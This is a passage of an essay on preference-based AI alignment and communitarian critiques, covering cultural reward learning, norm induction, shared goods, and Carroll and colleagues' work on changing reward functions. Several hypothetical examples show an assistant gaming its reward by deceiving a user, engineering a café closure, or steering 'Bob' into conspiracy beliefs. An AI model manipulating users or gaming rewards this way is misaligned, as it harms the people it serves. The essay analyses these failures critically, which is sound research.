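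The task has no onions, so the researchers translated the learned rewards by hand. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", with a reward of 1 for every agent. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", with a reward of 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the White-trained one. Running out of money carried a penalty of 1. After 100,000 practice episodes, the Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one. The agents tended to give when they had plenty and the other had run out. The difference in how often they donated remained when the researchers changed the episode length and the expenses.

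Learning a reward function has a real advantage here, because a program that had only copied players' movements would have been useless in the donation game, which has no kitchen to move around in. But once the researchers had entered 0.27 for one agent and 0.08 for the other, it was hardly surprising that the first gave more. No people played the donation game, so the experiment doesn't show whether those numbers describe how the two groups treat money. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that if people did play and the groups did not differ as predicted, the agents would be culturally misaligned. They cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

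### Averages and members

The groups differed, but much less than the people within each group did. The means and spreads that Oliveira and colleagues report imply that group membership accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in first-round sharing. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 percent. An agent that has learned its group's average is therefore a poor guide to any particular member.

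Men also shared more than women, and the team estimated that gender had twice the effect of culture. The White sample was 78 percent female and the Latino sample 52 percent, which could have produced part of the gap between them, although the team found that a significant difference remained after controlling for gender. The same procedure could have produced a "male" agent and a "female" agent with a larger gap between them. It finds the average of whatever group a designer gives it, and a group can have an average without its members sharing a value.

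By the third round, the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant, but a partner's earlier help had doubled how much people shared. The agents could not have learned this effect, because they trained only on the first round and their 18 numbers describe only the present moment. As with the promise, a designer could add the missing history, for example by recording whether the other player has helped before. But a communitarian can fairly say that some of what looked like a fixed cultural trait was a response to how other people behave. The stakes were also low, since participants received the same pay however many soups they delivered.

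Rajesh Rao, the senior author, suggested in a University of Washington press release that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it there. The evidence better supports a more modest use: using data about a group to set an assistant's starting probabilities for someone it has just met. Suppose nine in ten members of the fasting woman's congregation prefer skipping lunch on a fast day to eating it, and the tenth has the opposite preference, with the same difference of 1 and β of 2 as before. When the assistant meets a new member, it starts with a probability of 0.9 that he wants to fast. If it sees him eat on a fast day, this falls to 0.55, and if he eats on the next one too, it falls to 0.14. In an assistance game, the group provides the distribution from which θ comes, and the person's own behavior quickly outweighs it.

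### Telling a norm from a taste

An assistant that correctly predicts when members of the congregation will skip lunch may still be wrong about why they skip it. The onion game has the same problem. The other chef signaled for help, so a participant may have shared either because she cared about a stranger's score or because she had learned not to ignore requests. These motives would lead to different behavior when nobody asks for help.

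Suppose the fast falls every Wednesday and the assistant considers two explanations for why the woman skips lunch. Either she is on a diet that has her skip lunch on Wednesdays, or she is following her community's norm and would otherwise rather eat. On an ordinary fast day, skipping is worth 1 more to her than eating under both explanations, so both predict that she skips with probability 0.88. If the assistant starts with even odds between them, observing her on a hundred such Wednesdays will not change those odds.

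Then the elders lift the fast one week because of a heat wave. If she is dieting, skipping is still worth 1 more than eating, and she eats with probability 0.12. If she was following the norm, eating is now worth 1 more than skipping, and she eats with probability 0.88. When she eats, the assistant's probability that she was following the norm rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and it reaches 0.98 if she eats on a second Wednesday without a fast. The assistant learns more from one day on which the explanations predict different behavior than from years on which they predict the same behavior. It still might not be able to distinguish a devout woman from one who merely fears gossip, because both might eat once the elders allow it.

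Other people's behavior is evidence too. Suppose the assistant starts again from even odds and sees three of her neighbors skip lunch on the same fast day. If they are following a norm, the probability of this is 0.88 cubed, or 0.68. If they have no norm and are as likely to prefer eating as skipping, it is 0.5 cubed, or 0.125. The probability of a norm rises to about 0.85 without anyone lifting the fast. But a shared circumstance can produce the same pattern. If the only café nearby closes on Wednesdays, the neighbors may all miss lunch whether or not there is a norm.

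### Learning rules by watching

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turned this kind of inference into a general method. They give each agent its own reward function, which stands for its individual desires, and have it assume that nearly everyone also follows the same norms, whose content it must work out. A norm is a rule that sorts an agent's past behavior into compliant and not. The agent then acts to maximize

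R′ = R − Σ P(n) × C(n) × v(n)

R is the agent's own reward, and the sum runs over all candidate norms n. P(n) is the probability the agent assigns to n being in force, C(n) is the penalty it attaches to breaking n, and v(n) is 1 if the behavior breaks n and 0 if it does not. A hungry newcomer to the congregation might value lunch at 1 and attach a penalty of 2 to breaking the fast. If he is 88 percent sure that the norm exists, eating is worth 1 − 0.88 × 2 = −0.76, so he skips lunch.

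A communitarian should welcome this departure from the standard assistance game. The model represents the norm separately, rather than as part of any one person's θ, and the learner combines evidence about it from everyone it watches.

The experiments took place in a simulated orchard, where apples regrow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. One norm forbids agents to take apples from someone else's territory. Another requires agents in the cleaner role to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent dirty, and a third requires farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. A newcomer watched three experienced agents and considered 68 candidate norms. After each action, it used the Boltzmann rule to calculate how likely that action would be if a given norm were in force, then updated the norm's probability. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas methods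 that learn norms by trial and error need millions.

However, the learner also accepted many norms that did not exist. When five norms were in force, it had identified about four of them (83 percent) by the end, but it had accepted about nine false ones, so only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real. That share had fallen as observation went on. It was 47 percent a quarter of the way through, when the learner had found only 25 percent of the real norms.

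Some of the false norms arose because the learner, as a simplification, updated each norm separately. It therefore often accepted several overlapping versions of one rule, such as one that applies when the river is 30 percent dirty and another that applies at 40 percent. Others were regularities it mistook for rules, as with the closed café. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody moved about when it was more than 55 percent dirty, and the learner concluded that moving about then was forbidden.

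The learner made the opposite mistake about the farmers' duty to pay. Farmers had to chase their cleaners around the orchard to pay them and often failed, so after 300 steps the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. It failed to distinguish a duty that is hard to fulfill from one that does not exist. People make this distinction all the time, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say better learners should make it too.

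Duties that people rarely need to perform are also hard to pass on. In another experiment, newcomers who did not know the norms replaced agents as they died. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when they lived for 600. Only agents in a particular role showed what that role required, and learners re-sampled which norms to follow every 10 steps, which often made them abandon a duty halfway through. An assistant may have similar difficulty learning a congregation's duty to sit with the sick, which it might see somebody perform only twice a year.

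### Shared priorities

A group can share priorities as well as rules. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's priorities as weights on named values. In its example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city center and a slightly longer one on the highway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the highway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so she takes the highway even though it scores worse on efficiency.

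Two related papers extend this from individuals to societies. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups within a society have different priorities, which a single aggregate would misrepresent. It applies the idea to real data on people's choices between train trips. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. Each agent compares pairs of behaviors, both on each value ("which is safer?") and overall. The algorithm assigns each agent to the group whose value weights best predict its answers, adjusts the weights, and repeats. The designer sets only a maximum number of groups.

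The algorithm was tested on simulated agents whose true weights were known. Fifteen simulated firefighters had five sets of priorities, and the algorithm found four groups in most runs and five in the rest, matching about 97 percent of the agents' comparisons. In a driving task, 28 agents had 14 sets of priorities. The algorithm sorted these agents into four to six groups and still matched 91 percent of their comparisons.

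Grouping people by what they prefer avoids one weakness of the onion experiment. It would put a generous White player with the generous Latino players instead of averaging that player with other White people. But the members of such a group may never have met, while the communities that communitarians describe are made up of people who teach and answer to one another.

The method also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. That may be reasonable among doctors, one of the examples Holgado-Sánchez and his co-authors give. In their paper on individual agents, they concede that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies, and note that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. If two congregations both value fasting but disagree about whether juice breaks the fast, it would be wrong to describe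 their disagreement as a difference in how much fasting matters to them.

### What behavior leaves undetermined

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2017 that behavior alone cannot reveal what a person wants, so researchers assume some model of how people choose. A newer example shows how much can remain uncertain even when that model is exactly right.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network. The drivers were perfectly rational, as the learning algorithm assumed. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The algorithm learned to reproduce this driver's routes exactly, but it recovered weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. In this network, roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weightings of time and fuel can explain the same trips.

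The error does no harm while she drives the same car on the same roads. But when the researchers compared random pairs of routes, including bad ones she would never take, the recovered weights misjudged about one pair in twenty. The error could grow if her circumstances changed. An electric car generally uses more energy at highway speed, so saving time would conflict with saving energy, and an assistant with the recovered weights might send her on slower routes to serve a value she does not hold.

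Asking people how much better one behavior is than another can reduce the ambiguity. The same paper proves that if their reports follow the Boltzmann rule for two options exactly, a learner can recover the reward of every compared behavior up to a constant. Under the same assumption, if the reward is a weighted sum of p features, p + 1 well-chosen behaviors are enough in principle. In practice the researchers used 7,000 comparisons for each value on the road network and 10,000 in a firefighting task.

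The same ambiguity may affect the onion experiment. The donation task used the learned value of "other agent has onion" but not that of "onion on bridge", since the task has no bridge. But each recorded trace ended when a player put her onion down, before the other chef could pick it up, so the traces contain little direct evidence of how much she valued the other chef having one. If training had assigned more value to the onion being on the bridge and less to the other chef having it, the agents might have played the kitchen game just as well and donated less money.

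Recording more people does not help if they all face the same options. If forty members of a congregation skip lunch while the café is closed, a designer still can't tell whether the reason is the fast or the closed café, just as with one member. The designer would learn more from a week when the elders lift the fast, or from a second congregation in a town where the café stays open.

### Learning a norm and endorsing it

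On the formation claim, group learning answers the first of the three questions about a method, because a reward function can represent values that people learned from one another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model can also represent norms separately from anyone's desires. Group learning partly answers the second question, because a machine can learn such values when the evidence is varied enough and the designer's assumptions about compliance and shared meanings hold. Most of the support so far comes from simulations and a one-minute game.

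The method does not determine which values deserve to be served. Oliveira and colleagues warn that an AI which absorbs a culture's values will also absorb its stereotypes and prejudices, as children do when they acquire racial biases by watching adults. They propose filters to block behavior that is discriminatory, illegal, or contrary to the surrounding society's principles. Somebody still has to choose those principles by some means other than imitation, including when members of the society disagree about them. Even values that a group agrees on may not deserve to be served. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan let three learners start without any norms, the learners converged on shared ones, many of which served no purpose. The learners obeyed them anyway because the designers had penalized disobedience.

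The son's assistant would face the same difficulty if it learned from his whole town. Suppose it becomes certain that his neighbors follow a norm of visiting elderly parents on Saturdays. Football is still worth 2 to him and a visit 1, so under Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula the assistant should plan a visit if the penalty for breaking the norm is more than 1 and book the pitch if it is less. The assistant may be able to infer from the neighbors' behavior how much weight they give the norm, but not how much weight it should give the norm when planning for him.

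## Can goods held in common be written as individual preferences?

In *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990), Charles Taylor argues that people have some goods only jointly, and that these goods can't be broken down into a benefit for each person. If he is right, a method that starts from each person's own ranking may leave these goods out before it collects any data. A machine might learn that forty people skip lunch on the same day, and even that they do it because of a norm, without learning what they get from fasting together.

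### A dam and a friendship

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* explains, economists call a good public if it is non-rivalrous, meaning one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can provide it to one person without others getting it too. Clean water and national defense are classic examples.

Taylor's example is a dam, which protects everyone who lives by the stream. Its value is only the sum of what a dry house is worth to each resident, and people share it only because of the available technology and its cost. Taylor imagines surrounding his own land with a force field that keeps out floodwater, which would give him the whole benefit of a dam without protecting his neighbors. *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social* (Vuille 2013), a master's thesis on Taylor's essay, follows this argument step by step.

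A culture cannot be divided into private shares. Taylor points out that a person can value dealing with others frankly and as equals only if her culture has given such behavior a meaning. In a hierarchical society such as medieval Japan, he suggests, it would have seemed incomprehensible or even wrong. A dam is one of several ways to keep houses dry, but the goods that a culture makes possible cannot be had without it. Taylor concludes that if those goods are worth having, the culture is good in itself. Levy makes a similar distinction in *All Good Things*. He would welcome an innovation that turned roads into ordinary consumer goods, but he writes that communal goods affirm shared membership and meaning, so they are not a technical problem that an invention could solve.

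Vuille thinks Taylor's conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody can drink coffee or watch a film without matter, but this doesn't make matter good in itself. That seems right, since something can be necessary without being valuable for its own sake. He also objects that societies do exclude people from the benefits of culture, for example by denying them education. This objection is less damaging to Taylor, because excluding someone from a culture is different from having one all to oneself.

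Taylor has a better case with friendship. In another essay he describes two strangers in a hot train compartment. Both are mopping their foreheads, so each can see that the other is hot, and each knows that the other can see it. Then one of them remarks on the heat. Neither has learned anything, but the heat is now something they are enduring together. Friendship and love depend on this kind of common understanding, which must include the understanding that the relationship is worth something. Taylor writes that "the love is under threat" when two people no longer seem to value it in the same way.

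Vuille replies that a friendship is still good for one friend and good for the other, and that "good for us" adds only that they are close enough to say "we". He concludes that no good fits Taylor's description. But he had defined a social good as one good for two or more individuals, and he admits that this definition makes it hard to see how any could fit.

He does suggest the weaker and more easily applied idea that some things are good for one person only if they are also good for another. A party is no fun if the other guests are bored, and a race is dull if the rivals don't try to win. Suppose that an evening together is worth 3 to each of two friends if the other values it too, and worth nothing otherwise. This is consistent with both friends valuing the evening at 3 and with both valuing it at 0. A machine with an exact model of how each friend's valuation depended on the other's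 still couldn't determine whether the friendship was good for either of them. It would also need information about whether they had the common understanding that Taylor describes. A designer can therefore write this good into each friend's preferences, but only by including the state of the relationship in the description of the world.

### Preferences about other people

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives the preferentist's usual answer to such worries. Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, including other people's welfare. The reward function in an assistance game can include all of this, so the method need not assume that people are selfish.

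But Russell's answer treats two ways of caring about others as one. Amartya Sen distinguished them in *Rational Fools* (1977), calling them sympathy and commitment. A person has sympathy when someone else's welfare affects her own. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. If knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment.

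Sen described behavior based on sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because someone who is pleased by other people's pleasure may raise her own utility by helping them. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, argues that she need not be helping *in order to* feel better. In his reading, a choice is a commitment because of the person's reason for making it, rather than the effect she expects it to have on her welfare.

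Suppose an old man in the fasting woman's congregation is ill and she spends an afternoon sitting with him. She might go because his loneliness distresses her, or because she thinks she should, even though the visit will leave her no happier. A designer who wanted to capture her sympathy might reward the assistant for relieving her distress. The assistant could then earn the reward by telling her that the old man has company when he doesn't. Peacock points out that sympathy in Sen's sense links one person's welfare to another's actual welfare, which excludes relief based on a false belief. The assistance game can also exclude it if the designer makes the reward depend on how the man is doing rather than on what she believes about him.

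Commitment is harder for a preferentist to accommodate. Sen says that it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". A reward function can still rank the visit above staying at home, so the preferentist can still claim that preferences cover anything. But if her preferences include her commitments, satisfying them may not make her any better off, and he loses the simplest reason for satisfying them. He can argue instead that a machine should respect her decisions, but that is an appeal to autonomy, and Taylor's argument in *Atomism* was aimed at people who make that appeal.

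Sen also doubted that a single ranking could serve every purpose economists had for it, and he proposed ranking the rankings. Someone who ranks lamb above a vegetarian dish, for example, may wish she ranked them the other way round. He thought that evidence of commitment had to come from sources other than observed choices, such as introspection and discussion. The woman in the old man's room would spend the same afternoon there whichever motive she had. An assistant that only watches her will have trouble telling which it is, though it could ask her.

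### Adding up people who care about each other

When a machine serves one person, her concern for others makes the arithmetic no harder. With two people it can go badly wrong. Take two sisters, and let v1 and v2 be the value that each gets from her own life, such as her food and rest. Each sister's utility also includes a fraction, a, of the other's:

U1 = v1 + a × U2

U2 = v2 + a × U1

The two equations can be solved together even though each sister's utility depends on the other's. Substituting the second equation into the first gives U1 = (v1 + a × v2) / (1 − a²), and likewise U2 = (v2 + a × v1) / (1 − a²). With v1 = 4, v2 = 2 and a = 0.5, the first sister's utility is 5 / 0.75, or about 6.67, and the second's is 4 / 0.75, or about 5.33.

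An assistant that serves only the first sister would rank outcomes by v1 + 0.5 × v2, because dividing everything by 0.75 does not change the order. It would give the second sister's private gains half the weight of the first's, which is reasonable if that is how much the first sister cares about her.

A planner who serves both sisters and adds their utilities gets a total of 12, although their private values sum to 6. In general, the total is (v1 + v2) / (1 − a). Two strangers with the same private values who don't care about each other have a total of 6. An afternoon of help worth 1 adds 2 to the planner's total if it goes to either sister, but only 1 if it goes to a stranger. The planner would therefore prefer a private gain of 3.1 for the sisters to a gain of 6 for the strangers. At a = 0.9 the sisters would count ten times as much as strangers, and at a = 1 the equations have no solution.

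Rivalry has the opposite effect. If two rivals are each worse off when the other is happy, with a = −0.5, their total is 4, so the planner counts their private gains at two thirds of the normal weight. The planner therefore gives the most weight to people with loving families, less to people who live alone, and the least to people with enemies. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, but it doesn't settle whether numbers like these are the right ones to add.

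Whether the extra weight is a mistake depends partly on Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. If the sisters feel sympathy, both are glad when one of them eats well, and a planner who cares about welfare arguably should count both. Even then, a factor of two may be too much, because it comes from an endless loop in which one sister is glad that the other is glad about her good fortune, and so on. If each cared only about the other's private value, their utilities would be 5 and 4, for a total of 9. But if the sisters help each other out of commitment, the extra numbers may not be anyone's welfare. The planner has counted one sister's view of what she owes the other as if it were a further benefit.

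The standard repair is to count only the private part of each person's preferences. This brings the sisters' total to 6, the same as the strangers', and excludes the rivals' spite. Unfortunately, it also excludes the pleasure people take in one another's lives and everything they do out of commitment.

The repair can also discard a shared good entirely. Suppose the sisters have dinner together every Friday, and the planner can offer each of them a slightly better meal in a different town. The sum of their private values rises from 6 to 6.2, so the planner separates them. A designer could count company at dinner among the private values, but if each sister enjoys the dinner only when the other does, this brings back the dependence between them that the repair was meant to remove. Either way, someone has to decide whether company counts as a private value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan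 and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about other attempts to clean up preferences, such as correcting them for bias or excluding choices made under addiction. Each attempt relies on a judgment about human flourishing that the preferences do not supply.

### A fast that is older than its members

Two congregations might keep the same fast on the same day, equally sincerely, though one inherited it from its members' grandparents and the other adopted it last spring from a book. If someone in the first congregation values carrying on what her grandparents did, her reward function has to distinguish two situations that look identical today. A Markov reward function, which depends only on the present situation and action, can't do this unless the designer adds the missing history to the description of the present, as with the promise.

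In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways of defining a task: as a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation), as an ordering of policies, and as an ordering of sequences of events. They proved that for each one, there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

One of their cases has four possible policies, of which three are equally acceptable and one is bad. A congregation's customs could easily have this structure. Suppose there are two fast days each week and members must keep at least one. Keeping both, only the first or only the second is equally acceptable, but keeping neither is not. If the reward on each day depends only on what a member does that day, keeping both must score the same as keeping only the first, so fasting and eating must be worth the same on the second day.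 Keeping both must also score the same as keeping only the second, so fasting and eating must be worth the same on the first day. But then keeping neither scores the same as the other three policies, whatever rewards the designer chooses.

The designer could stop treating the three acceptable options as equal and give a reward of 1 for each fast kept. The totals are then 2, 1, 1 and 0, which puts the bad option last. But an assistant with this reward would try to get her to keep both fasts every week, which the custom doesn't require.

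The designer can solve the problem by including in the description of the second day whether she fasted on the first, then subtracting 1 on the second day only if she has eaten on both. The acceptable options now score 0 and the bad one −1.

This took one yes-or-no fact, but the record can grow quickly. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on arbitrary histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows very rapidly as they get longer. If a congregation has 52 weekly fasts in a year, a record of which ones it kept has 2^52 possible values, or about 4.5 quadrillion, while a count of how many it kept has only 53. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend compact ways of handling time, such as temporal logics and reward machines. Temporal logics can state a condition like "at least one fast each week", and reward machines keep track of the stage a sequence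 of events has reached.

So the theorem does not rule out representing traditions in a reward function. But the members of a tradition often disagree about which parts of its past matter. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three further classes of task that pose difficulties, including "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a woman who has left the congregation may care a good deal that she could go back, even if she never does.

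### What the ranking leaves out

Edelman and colleagues accept that preference models can technically include concern for others, social roles and norms, but argue that these models lose the social meaning of what people do. For example, clapping is how audience members express appreciation. A preference model either gives clapping its own reward or explains it by some later benefit, and both approaches leave out the idea of appreciation.

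The loss may be harmless if the aim is only to predict who will clap, but it becomes dangerous when a machine acts on the model. Suppose a designer represents the fasting woman's shared good as a reward for every day on which forty members of her congregation skip lunch. A capable assistant could earn this reward by getting the only nearby café to close on Wednesdays, which would leave the members hungry but not fasting. If the designer instead rewards forty members *keeping the fast together*, the assistant needs information about what counts as keeping it. A language model has probably learned a fair amount about this from what people have written about fasts, rather than from anyone's ranking of options. Edelman and colleagues are therefore right that a ranking does not contain the meaning, but a system that maximizes a reward may still be able to use the meaning if it gets it from another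 source.

They also argue that individual preferences are a poor model of how people reason in groups. Many people ask what would happen if everyone did as they are about to do, or what their role requires of them. Suppose the survival of the fast is worth 100 to the woman, lunch is worth 1, and her eating today would raise the chance of the fast dying out by one in a thousand. The expected loss is 0.1, so a machine that maximizes her reward would order lunch. If every member has a machine that reasons this way, the fast may well die out, although each member values it a hundred times as much as lunch. Writing the shared good into each member's preferences has turned it into a public good like the dam, which everyone wants but is tempted to leave to others. A member who instead asks what would happen if they all ate would compare 1 with 100 and decide to fast.

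A designer can get the right behavior by adding a reward of 2 for taking part. The model will then predict correctly that she skips lunch on an ordinary Wednesday, but it represents taking part as a private benefit, so it will also predict that she keeps fasting after the congregation has dissolved, unless the designer makes the reward depend on the others taking part. Edelman and colleagues want to replace such fixes with "thick" models of value, which keep the reasons for a value attached to it, though they concede that these models are still mostly theoretical.

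### Representing a good and explaining it

A careful designer can write a reward function that ranks outcomes as someone who values a friendship or a tradition would. But Taylor was also asking what makes these things good, and very different answers to that question are compatible with the same correct ranking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a society whose members care only about their private lives, but whose institutions are so well designed that high salaries and mutual surveillance lead people to fill every public role properly. A judge there makes consistent rulings just to collect her paycheck. Philosophers in the common good tradition say that something is missing even if the incentives never fail. In their view, the relationship between fellow citizens requires them to care about their common affairs, much as parents must care about their children and not feed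 them merely to avoid a fine. A preferentist can find fault with this society only if somebody in it would prefer it to be different. He could add a term to the reward function for citizens who care, but his reason for adding it would have to come from outside the function.

The same disagreement can arise over a good that only two people share. Suppose two old friends have dinner together every month, and over a year or so each comes to rank the dinner slightly below an evening at home, without saying so. Their assistants infer the new rankings correctly and cancel the dinners, and both friends are mildly relieved. If the friendship was good because the friends ranked it highly, the assistants have done nothing wrong. But if the friends were responding to a value the friendship already had, the assistants have helped them lose something. The choices the friends made in earlier years would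 have looked the same in either case.

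## What should the assistant serve when values change?

The two friends' assistants cancelled the monthly dinners because each friend had come to rank them lower. A year earlier, both friends would have told the assistants to keep the dinners. An assistance game with a fixed θ cannot represent a disagreement between a person and her earlier self, and the constitution claim implies that such disagreements can be serious. If some attachments make a person who she is, losing one also changes the standard by which she judges whether her assistant has helped her.

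Many changes in what a person wants create no conflict over what the assistant should do. If the fasting woman switches from tea to coffee, her earlier and later selves agree that the assistant should bring her whatever she likes at the time. If she loses her faith, they may not agree about anything the assistant should do on a fast day. The earlier self might want it to help her back into the congregation, while the later self might want it to stop mentioning the fast. On Sandel's view, there is no unencumbered self behind the two that could settle the disagreement.

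The problem also arises without communal attachments. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. But Alice may care about her health on both occasions and can reason from that concern, whereas a woman who has lost her faith may no longer accept any of her former reasons for fasting.

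### Five ways to stop fasting

Perhaps the assistant should follow the later self only if the change came about in the right way. The woman might have stopped fasting through any of the following:

- Information: a doctor tells her that fasting is dangerous with her new medicine.
- Reflection: she decides that the point of the fast is to help the poor, and that giving away her lunch money would do this better.
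- Choice: she marries into another religion, knowing that life there will change what she cares about.
- Drift: she moves to a town with no congregation, and after three years the fast means little to her.
- Pressure: her colleagues mock her until she eats with them, and in time she no longer wants to fast.

In a common refinement of preferentism, the machine serves *informed* preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully. This handles changes of preference that come from new information or further reflection. The woman who fasted last month would have stopped if she had known about the medicine, so her earlier and later preferences agree once both take the facts into account.

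In the other three cases there may be no mistake to correct. Before her marriage, she could know a great deal about both religions and expect to be glad of whichever she chose. When she drifted away from the fast, she learned nothing new about it. People can also pressure her by laughing at her, without telling her anything false. Asking what she would want if she were informed would then give one answer while she was fasting and a different one after she stopped.

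A defender could say that careful thought would undo the effect of pressure, because nobody wants to have been bullied out of her faith. That is sometimes true, but people can also be glad to be rid of something others shamed them out of. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that anyone could consult the ideal self this defense relies on, noting that the philosopher Roderick Firth required his ideal judge to be omniscient.

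Asking the woman what she values may not settle the question, because pressure affects what people say. Edelman and colleagues note that when researchers ask people to state their values in free text, some answer with slogans such as "Family Values", which may only signal their political tribe.

It is even harder to tell from her choices what caused the change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, over three to five sessions of 60 pairs each. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. These changes alone don't show that anyone's values changed, since people with a fixed ranking also choose inconsistently, as the fasting woman does.

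The same study offers better evidence of real change. When the team fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some people seemed to be simplifying, because they considered fewer facts about the patients over time. Others appeared to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues want AI to follow a considered change of mind and ignore changes caused by tiredness, but they conclude that methods based only on choices are bad at distinguishing the two.

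### Bob and the conspiracy theories

So far the assistant has only watched values change, but it can also change them. Carroll and colleagues build this into the mathematics with a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary decision problem, the machine's action changes the situation, and a single reward function scores the result. In theirs, the action can also change θ:

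P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that situation s becomes s′ and the person goes from θ to θ′ when the machine takes action a. θ covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, which can score any moment, including those when she has a different θ. The model can therefore represent how the believer evaluates the years after she stops believing.

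Their main example is about a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. The two Bobs score these actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Believing Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. The first act of influence scores −100, because ordinary Bob hates it, but each later one scores +100. After two steps, influence totals 0 and inaction totals 20. After three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and after ten they are 800 and 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, against the wishes he has when it starts.

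The result doesn't depend much on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues consider cases where a person has two possible selves and can't change back. They prove that, over a long enough period, the system gets more reward by influencing the person to change if the new self's average reward would be higher than the best the system could achieve for the old self.

The designer could instead score every step by Bob's initial preferences. If Bob starts out ordinary, influence scores −300 over three steps and inaction scores 30, so the system leaves him alone. But if he starts out as a believer, the same rule makes the system show him conspiracy theories indefinitely, and win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the system on his latest preferences might not change its behavior, because it would have kept him a believer and he would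 still ask for conspiracy theories.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose judgment counts. The table shows each notion's main weakness and what it recommends for ordinary Bob over three or more steps.

| Notion | Who scores each step | Ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as he is at that step | Convert him | Favors creating a self that is easier to please |
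| Final reward | The person as he is at the end | Convert him | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The person as he was at the start | Leave him alone | Locks in his starting values, good or bad |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the machine | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving on how he would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the machine may not alter how his values develop | Leave him alone | Forbids good influence along with bad |
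| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no planning ahead | Leave him alone | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Requires the designer to know which self is right |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self, each of whom must do at least as well as if the machine did nothing | Leave him alone | Often permits nothing |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. It picks a policy that no possible self considers worse than inaction, and that the system can't improve for one self without making it worse for another.

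Most of these notions protect ordinary Bob, but some do so partly by luck. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. Judged by his initial preferences, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate his life at −10 a step. The natural shifts and myopic rewards favor the same policy. Real-time reward leaves Derek alone, although it converts Bob.

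Shorter planning creates other problems. A myopic system never plans to convert Bob, because the first step looks bad, but it will serve clickbait. People enjoy clickbait at the time, but it later makes them distrust the recommendations. A system that optimizes real-time reward over a longer period avoids clickbait until the last step, when no later disappointment can count against it.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD get both Bob and Derek right, but they do so by recommending inaction. A designer might accept inaction for conspiracy theories, but a therapy chatbot or a tutor is meant to change people.

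Existing systems already reflect one of these choices, usually without anybody having discussed it. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems trained on clicks to real-time reward, because each click shows what the user wants at that moment. They compare RLHF for language models to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The standard assistance game is closest to initial reward, because its θ never changes.

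### The same numbers in a welcome story

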